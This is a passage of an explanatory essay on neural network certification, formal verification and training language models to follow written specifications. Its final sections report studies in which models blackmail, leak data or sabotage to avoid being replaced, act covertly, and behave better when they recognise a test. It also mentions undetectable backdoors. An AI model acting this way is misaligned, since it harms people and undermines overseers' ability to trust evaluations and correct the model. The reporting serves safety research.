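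Lin and colleagues' method, LBS, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the image, works out how noise would spread the scores, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. Computing a certificate took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5 on ImageNet.

The reported accuracy of LBS is hard to accept as a guarantee. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, it certified 75.2% of images with a network that had never trained on noise. With noise of 0.5, certifying an image at this radius requires a vote share of at least 97.7%. When Lin and colleagues sampled the votes of such a network directly, they could not certify any images at that radius. The statistical limit in LBS covers errors in sampling from the simple distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes.

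### Choosing between the two methods

The table compares LipNeXt with two versions of smoothing on ImageNet. The accuracies are for radius 1, with each network's settings chosen for that radius.

| | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | Smoothed ResNet-50 | Smoothing with a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, apart from rounding | At most 0.1% chance of error per image | Small chance of error per image |
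| Forward passes per certificate | 1 | About 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Network required | Special design, trained from scratch | Any design, trained on noisy images | Existing classifier and diffusion model |
| Clean accuracy | 41.0% | 57% | 77.1% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.4% | 37% | 54.3% |

The version with a diffusion model benefits from extra training data, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the smoothed ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone and still did much better than LipNeXt, despite having far fewer weights. Smoothing is the better choice when accuracy matters most and a certificate can take seconds or minutes. It is impractical for a system that needs a certificate for every video frame, whereas LipNeXt gives one with every answer.

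Both methods certify much less than adversarial training appears to achieve. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy after fine-tuning the classifier, while the best adversarially trained network keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Some of that 22-point gap may be robustness that the certificates fail to prove, and stronger attacks may narrow it by lowering the 87.28% figure.

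### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a network's answer will stay the same under small input changes, but the answer may still be wrong. A network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass may confidently classify a cow on a beach as a camel, and a certificate would then guarantee the same wrong answer for every similar picture. Certified accuracy counts only the certified answers that are correct, but a user without labels cannot check which ones those are.

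The certified radius is also small. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by 255 brightness steps or a thousand values by 8. Spread over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, it changes each by less than one step. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 on the change to each value allows perturbations of length up to 1.74, but Carlini and colleagues reached only 35.5% certified accuracy even at radius 1. Moving the camera slightly can change a picture by far more than any of these radii.

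An input may already be perturbed when it arrives. If the system rejects every input it cannot certify at radius ε, no attack within ε can make it give a changed answer, because the original image also lies inside the certified region. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to reject attacks on ordinary networks, with a local estimate in place of the unknown Lipschitz constant. On a CIFAR-10 network, its detectors rejected every attack tested within the limit, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of those attacks. Such a system can also reject too many unaltered images to be usable. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them, and adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

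Language models pose a further problem because standard attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the others, has no Lipschitz constant. It uses products of the inputs to calculate a weight for each token, then applies those weights to the inputs. The function x² similarly has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Researchers have replaced the products with squared distances, but the resulting limit on sensitivity rises as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Zargarbashi and colleagues do list a small image transformer, CertViT, that certifies 21.7% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, about half of LipNeXt's figure.

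Smoothing works with attention because it uses only the network's answers. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, certifying the answers against inserted tokens. Full smoothing certified 84.7% of the answers against one inserted token and 14.5% against five. ProxC certified 66.3% and 4.5%. A paraphrase can easily change more than five tokens. A chatbot's free-form replies are even harder to certify this way because the method counts votes for identical answers.

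## Writing formal requirements and proving that a network meets them

Some requirements cannot come from training data, because they concern inputs that no dataset contains. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give robustness as an example. A network f is robust around a known input x̂ if

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

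A dataset can supply x̂, but the condition covers every x near x̂, and almost none of those points will ever appear in a dataset. More data would add examples without filling the space around each one.

Someone therefore has to write the requirement as a formula, called a formal specification. Verification then proves that a network meets the formula for every input the formula covers. The certificates from Lipschitz networks and smoothing prove only that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. Solvers can check many other formulas, and they work on networks that weren't designed for verification.

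### A rule for avoiding other aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Certified aircraft hardware might not have had enough memory for the table, so they tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver on these prototype networks.

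Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

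Simulated flights cannot rule out bad advice. Earlier testing covered 1.5 million encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between any two encounters that the testers tried. A formal rule covers whole ranges instead. The engineers' second rule is that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it as two conditions:

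inputs: distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s, intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s

outputs: clear < weak left, or clear < weak right, or clear < strong left, or clear < strong right

Each name in the second line stands for the score of that advice. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but not the second. Here, a counterexample would be a distant, slow intruder for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as every other piece of advice. If the solver can show that no such input exists, it has proved the rule.

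Katz and colleagues checked ten rules. They proved on 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. The second rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. In another case the solver found a real fault, an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A counterexample proves only that the network violates the formula, and a person still has to decide which of them is wrong.

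### Local, global and domain-specific requirements

The ACAS Xu rules are domain-specific because they depend on what the inputs mean. Most work on images instead uses local requirements, which can be written without knowing what each input means.

| Kind | Example | Inputs covered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The label stays the same near one known picture | A small region around that picture | No guarantee anywhere else |
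| Global | Any two similar inputs get similar scores | All inputs | The solver has to reason about two copies of the network |
| Domain-specific | A distant, slow intruder never makes "clear" the worst advice | A region with a physical meaning | Someone has to know the right rule |

Local proofs get harder as the region grows. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that input changes of up to 0.01 do not change the network's advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They managed global proofs only on small networks.

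A global requirement also can't be that similar inputs always get the same label. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. The formula therefore has to limit the change in the scores or make an exception for inputs near the boundary. Some of the requirements that Cordeiro and colleagues describe do this.

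### A proof with intervals

The simplest way to prove a requirement is to calculate the range of every neuron in turn. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons,

y = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z), a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b lies between 0 and 0.4. The requirement is that y is never negative. The first row of the table works out the ranges for all the allowed inputs.

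| Values of a | a − b | ReLU(a − b) | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.7 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.7 |

The first row guarantees only that y is at least −0.1, which neither proves nor disproves the requirement. The value −0.1 combines the smallest output of the first neuron with the largest output of the second. No input produces both, because the first neuron gives 0 only when a is at most 0.4 and the second gives 0.1 only when a is 0.7. Intervals don't record that both outputs depend on a. Splitting the range of a at 0.5 recovers enough of this dependence to prove the requirement, since y is at least 0 in each half.

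Better bounds keep the inputs in the formula for longer. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Using the left side for the first neuron and the right side for the second gives

y ≥ α(a − b) − 0.125(a + b − 0.3)

With α = 0.125, a cancels out and the right-hand side becomes 0.0375 − 0.25b, which is at least −0.0625. This bound is tighter than −0.1 but still doesn't prove the requirement, so the solver would have to split here too. Leading tools use gradients to search for good values of α, much as training uses them to search for good weights.

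### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies the same idea to larger networks:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole region. If they prove the requirement, stop.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, for instance with PGD. If there is one, the requirement is false.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

The proof is complete when every part has passed. The solver can split the range of an input, as in the example, which works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. With the thousands of inputs in a picture, it usually splits on a neuron instead. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the other assumes that it is negative, so the ReLU gives zero. Each branch is simpler because the neuron is now linear. Once every neuron in a branch is linear, the solver can check that branch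 exactly with linear programming, a standard method for linear inequalities.

In the worst case, n neurons lead to 2ⁿ combinations. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would give about 10⁹⁰, but good bounds make most of the splits unnecessary. With Reluplex, a solver based on linear programming, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often fixed all the others. Even so, proving the first ACAS Xu rule on 41 networks took an average of 2.7 hours per network and 1.5 million splits in total, and the solver ran out of time on four more networks.

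No improvement in the bounds is likely to remove the worst case, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which each variable is true or false and every clause, such as "p or not q or r", must come out true. A ReLU network can calculate whether that clause is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

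clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

This gives 0 if p and r are false and q is true, and 1 otherwise. The sum of n clauses is n only if all of them are true, so the requirement "the sum is always less than n" fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which it can do by calculating x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, since this is zero only at 0 and 1. (The formula printed in *Reluplex* for this step also accepts values between 0 and 1, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

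### What solvers managed in 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP contest measures the progress of verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 cases. Each case combines a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the requirement or finding a valid counterexample. Thirteen tools took part, up from the seven listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

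| Tool | Requirements proved | Counterexamples found | Share of cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT (third place) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, calculates linear bounds and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting seems to matter mostly for proofs. Some of the difference may instead be because SuperSimple has results for only 17 benchmarks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

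The 93.8% doesn't mean that solvers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but some of the cases involving the largest ones are easier to verify than the network's size suggests. One network with 67 million weights has only two inputs, and the 18 cases for the 138-million-weight image classifier include some in which only one pixel changes. In the benchmark devoted to image transformers, both networks had fewer than 80,000 weights, far below the billions in a large language model. Almost a third of all the cases came from one benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 weights. But some of the benchmarks' designers had removed the easy cases, which lowers the score.

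In a new benchmark, Kaulen gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image networks trained to be easy to verify. It still ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for the worst network. On CIFAR-10, the better of two networks had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 to each input value. The best adversarially trained network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, but that robustness is not proven.

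Solvers are complicated programs and have bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The winner had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and another tool had 955 because of a last-minute bug. A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists is harder, so some solvers write out their proof for a much simpler program to check. The organisers hope to make this compulsory one day.

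The contest also adopted a richer language for requirements, VNN-LIB 2.0. The old version could refer to only one network, applied once. It had no shorthand for long lists of numbers, so a robustness requirement that fits on one line of mathematics could take about two thousand lines. The new version has a precise grammar and allows several networks, repeated use of the same network, and non-linear formulas. An engineer can now write directly that a compressed network must agree with the original, or that a larger input must never produce a smaller estimate.

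### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Rounding can undermine a solver's proof just as it can a Lipschitz certificate, because most solvers also assume exact arithmetic. In the two-neuron example, the lower bound on y for a between 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, a program that calculates the second neuron as (a + b) − 1 gets about −0.0000000000000001 instead, and the proof fails. Calculating it as (a − 1) + b gives exactly 0, so the proof succeeds. The usual file format for networks does not specify the order of additions, and different processors and software use different orders.

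In this case rounding only spoils a correct proof, and one more split would repair it, because the true value of y never falls below 0.1 in that half. Rounding can also make a solver accept an incorrect proof. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found errors when networks were run on inputs from regions a solver had declared safe, and other work that built networks with a hidden backdoor that a solver misses if it ignores rounding. To guard against this, a solver can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, for example, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor.

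Rounding also made it unclear which tools were right in the contest. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers were defensible. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

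### Training towards a requirement

A solver is of little use if the network simply breaks the rule, and ordinary training gives a network no reason to follow it. Developers can add the rule to the loss by translating logic into arithmetic. In a translation called DL2, zero means that the network meets the rule, and larger numbers mean a worse violation:

| Logic | Loss |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(0, s − t) |
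| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

The sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and the product is zero if either part is. (A table in the paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the last two rows.) Suppose an ACAS Xu network breaks the second rule by giving "clear of conflict" a score of 0.9 and the turns 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The rule is satisfied if any turn scores higher than "clear", so the loss is

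0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0024

The gradient is four times as large for the gap of 0.1 as for the gap of 0.4, so gradient descent mostly reduces the gap that is easiest to close. Equal values would also give a loss of zero, so a strict "less than" needs a small extra term.

Flinkow and colleagues combine this with a search for the worst input, as in adversarial training:

loss = λ · usual loss + (1 − λ) · max over x′ in the allowed region of (rule's loss at x′)

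The allowed region can now be any range of speeds and distances that the rule specifies, rather than only a small box around a training example. The tests used MNIST digits and a small network that steers a gliding drone along a straight path by moving its centre of mass. The table shows how often the networks still met each requirement when PGD searched for a violation.

| Requirement | Ordinary training | Training with DL2 |
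|---|---|---|
| Digits: scores move by at most 0.05 when pixels change by up to 0.3 | 0.49% | 92.38% |
| Drone: pitch down when far above the path | 34.38% | 98.44% |
| Drone: steer moderately when near the path at a suitable angle | 0.00% | 95.31% |
| Drone: pitch up when just above the path, diving quickly and moving fast | 0.00% | 95.31% |
| Drone: near the path, the output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 0.00% | 71.88% |

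The networks became less accurate at their original tasks. Accuracy on digits fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. The drone network's typical error rose from 3% of its output range to between 5.5% and 15%, depending on the rule. The drone percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from a few dozen test points.

Training a network with a rule makes it more likely that a solver can later prove the network obeys it, but none of these figures is itself a proof, so the solver is still needed. Developers also have to make sure that training and verification use the same rule. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the formula used in training often differs from the one verified later, and that a language called Vehicle can produce both from a single specification.

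A formula can also contain mistakes. As printed, the drone rule about diving defines "moving fast" as a forward speed of at most −0.3 metres per second, although the allowed speeds run from 0.97 to 3.49. No allowed input meets that condition, so every network would satisfy the rule and a solver would report it as proved. The printed limit is presumably a misprint, since the ordinary network failed the rule in the experiment. Before trying to prove a rule, an engineer should check that at least one realistic input meets its conditions.

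### When nobody can write the formula

Engineers can write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A car's camera produces millions of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that defines "contains a pedestrian" in terms of them. Such a formula could detect pedestrians without a neural network. A project page at Imperial College London calls this "the problem of the missing spec".

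The usual substitute is a set of labelled examples, with the requirement that the network give the right label everywhere in a small region around each one. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that on MNIST such regions around the training images covered none of the test images. In one example, a handwritten 1 from the test set differed from the nearest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.2 to that training image made the network classify it as an 8, so any region that a solver can verify around it must be smaller than 0.2 and cannot include the test image. A solver could therefore verify the region around every training image without proving anything about new handwritten digits.

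Geng and colleagues propose describing each class by the neurons it activates:

1. Run all the training images of one digit through the network and record which neurons are active, meaning that their input is positive.
2. Keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these images and those that are inactive for at least 99%.
3. Ask the solver to prove that every possible input with this pattern gets the right label.

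For the digit 1, the solver proved this for the whole input space, and 84% of the test images of a 1 fitted the pattern. The share across all ten digits was 78%, but the reported proof for the whole space is for the 1. A looser pattern, made only of neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of a 1, fitted 99% of the test images of that digit, but the solver found inputs fitting this pattern that the network classified as other digits. On CIFAR-10, the method gave proofs for three of seven images when each value could change by 0.12, and those proofs ruled out only one wrong label per image.

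This approach has a weakness, because the specification comes partly from the network itself. If the network uses a shortcut such as grass to recognise cows, the pattern for "cow" will include neurons that respond to grass, so people still have to check that the pattern corresponds to what it is meant to represent. Smaller patterns might make this easier. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the fewest neurons that still allow a proof. A specification with fewer neurons covers more inputs and shows which neurons the decision depends on.

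Another option is to take the requirement from an older program that does the same job. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) does this for networks that manage computer systems, with tasks such as choosing the quality of a video stream. Experts can read the resulting rules, which also apply to other networks. This works only where a trustworthy program exists, and there is none for recognising pedestrians.

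Researchers can also verify a network together with an image generator. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and its estimate must stay close to the distance given to the generator as long as all five inputs stay within small specified ranges. This requirement is meaningful and involves only five inputs, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may exclude conditions such as fog.

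### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a perfect proof about ACAS Xu's advice would not show that the aircraft never collide. That also depends on how they move, how quickly they respond and what the intruder does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include all of this, and to do so for advanced AI systems in general. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows for certain.
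- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

For ACAS Xu, the world model would contain the physics of flight and what an intruder might do. The specification might be that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, and the verifier would have to prove that this holds when the network gives the advice.

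The argument for the scheme is that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger, and an AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Relying on test results also means assuming that the future will resemble the test, although powerful AI would change the world it works in. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade.

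The main objection is that no theory predicts how people will respond to an AI assistant's emails as well as physics predicts the load on a bridge. A proof holds only in the world model, so if the model leaves out a way to cause harm, the proof does too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest erring on the side of caution by letting the model include more than can really happen. But if people in the model might react to an email in any way, hardly any email is provably harmless, and the assistant can do almost nothing.

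Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several definitions at once or learning them. Learned definitions, like any other learned mapping, could fail on unfamiliar cases, which is the original problem. Geng and colleagues similarly argue that, for images, writing a proper specification by hand is no easier than programming the solution.

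Solvers are nowhere near proving anything useful about all the weights of a large language model, but they may not need to. The proposed guarantee applies to the whole system, including any other software and hardware around the AI. A small component that blocks unsafe actions might be enough, and it could be simple enough to verify. This approach is promising for systems such as aircraft or chemical plants, where engineers know the physics and can say what must never happen. For a general assistant, nobody has yet produced a world model that such a component could use.

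AI could make the proving easier. Researchers have already used Claude Code to build a leading solver, Vibecheck, and language models could also write proofs about ordinary software. Nobody would have to trust the model's reasoning, because a separate program can check each proof.

Ordinary programs consist of meaningful steps that a proof can follow, whereas a network's weights have no such structure. Some requirements for programs are also easy to state, such as never crashing with a memory error. Easier software proofs would not provide a formula for "pedestrian" or "harm", or a model of how people behave, and they would not make the search for counterexamples in a network easier in the worst case. They could still help verify the software around a network, such as a component that blocks unsafe actions, the code that runs the network on a particular processor, or the solver.

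## Writing down desired behaviour for language models

Nobody has a formula for "harm", but people can describe in ordinary language how an assistant should act, explain why and give examples. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that do this and train their models to follow them. No solver can check a network against such a text, so there is no proof that the model will follow it. The advantage of this approach is that a principle can apply to situations that no training example covers, provided the model has learned the principle and not just the examples.

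### What the documents contain

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to what people intend.

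The five values often conflict, and so do the instructions a model receives. The Model Spec therefore ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. Defaults are weaker. The model avoids abuse by default, for example, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should normally get one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

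Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character and judgement. It is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against relying on a very capable model to work all this out from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and a single vague rule would leave people nothing definite to debate. This is a good argument for having a document, but it doesn't show that training can make a model follow one.

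OpenAI's March article gives several reasons why models fall short of the Model Spec, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. In October the company again said its current models did not fully meet the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

### From text to behaviour

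The quickest method is to put the document, or part of it, into the prompt. This needs no training, but the model has to process the text in every conversation. Two phrasings that mean the same thing to people can also affect the model differently, and the instructions stop working when someone removes them.

Training on graded answers has a more lasting effect. A model answers many requests, and a grader, usually another model, compares the answers with the document. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the best answers or uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses its constitution in both kinds of training.

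Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also trains the model to reason from the text:

1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and have it work out how they apply before it answers.
2. Have a grader that can see the rules discard poor reasoning and poor answers.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
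4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the rules scores the answers.

A developer can also train the model on documents *about* the desired behaviour, such as articles that discuss the constitution or stories in which an AI follows it. This training usually happens before the model learns to hold conversations. The developer hopes the model will later act like the AI the documents describe.

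### Examples that leave the reason open

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* to show why documents might help. They wanted to teach a model to prefer affordable things, using only conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those choices would also fit a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese. So the examples underspecify the lesson, as pictures of cows on grass do.

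The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese choices by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations, so that only the explanation differed. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

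Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none of which involved such a task.

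| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After fine-tuning with reasoning | After documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column uses the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning, so it does not test the full method. Its disadvantage also shrank as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,250 to as many as 80,000 examples, and both approaches came close to zero on Qwen3-32B. Documents therefore seem most useful when good examples are scarce. With them, a similar result took 10 to 60 times fewer examples, although the documents themselves came to 41 million tokens.

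The test was also only partly new to the model. The email task was unfamiliar, but the temptation in it, self-preservation, was the main subject of the specification that Li and colleagues wrote for this experiment. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

They also compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed sub-rules to match the second's length. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations worked better than sub-rules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify the harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

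### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from a company's own models. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had used ordinary chats without agents or tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

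Researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Temptations like those in the test, with answers that resist them | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
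| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of resisting almost the same temptation made surprisingly little difference. The researchers then got better answers by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. These answers explained why the assistant held back, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

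In the advice dataset, the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the AI's answers mattered far more than the quality of the questions. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the questions raised misbehaviour only to 2%.

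Training on temptations like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on a broader set of automated audits that the training had not targeted. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It had trained on staged temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These two models differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like temptations risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

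Training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In tests on a smaller model, the documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Adding unneeded tools to the chats used in such training also improved behaviour in the staged temptations, probably because it made the training situations more varied.

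The training carried over to a new role and format, but the moral problem was much the same. The advice conversations look nothing like an agent reading company email, yet many of them concern someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight, which is also the choice the AI faces in the test. The better audit results suggest wider benefits, although those audits also cover a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

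### Does the model behave well only when it recognises a test?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of deliberative alignment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, the first of which ruled out covert actions and strategic deception, and trained two OpenAI models to reason from them. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks.

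Covert actions on unfamiliar tasks fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it, so they could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts covertly at a rate r. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

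measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If the real-use rate r had stayed at 13%, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to score 0.4%. More likely, the training also changed the underlying behaviour. But if the trained model recognised 90% of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean 4% in real use. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate of a, the share of tests it recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

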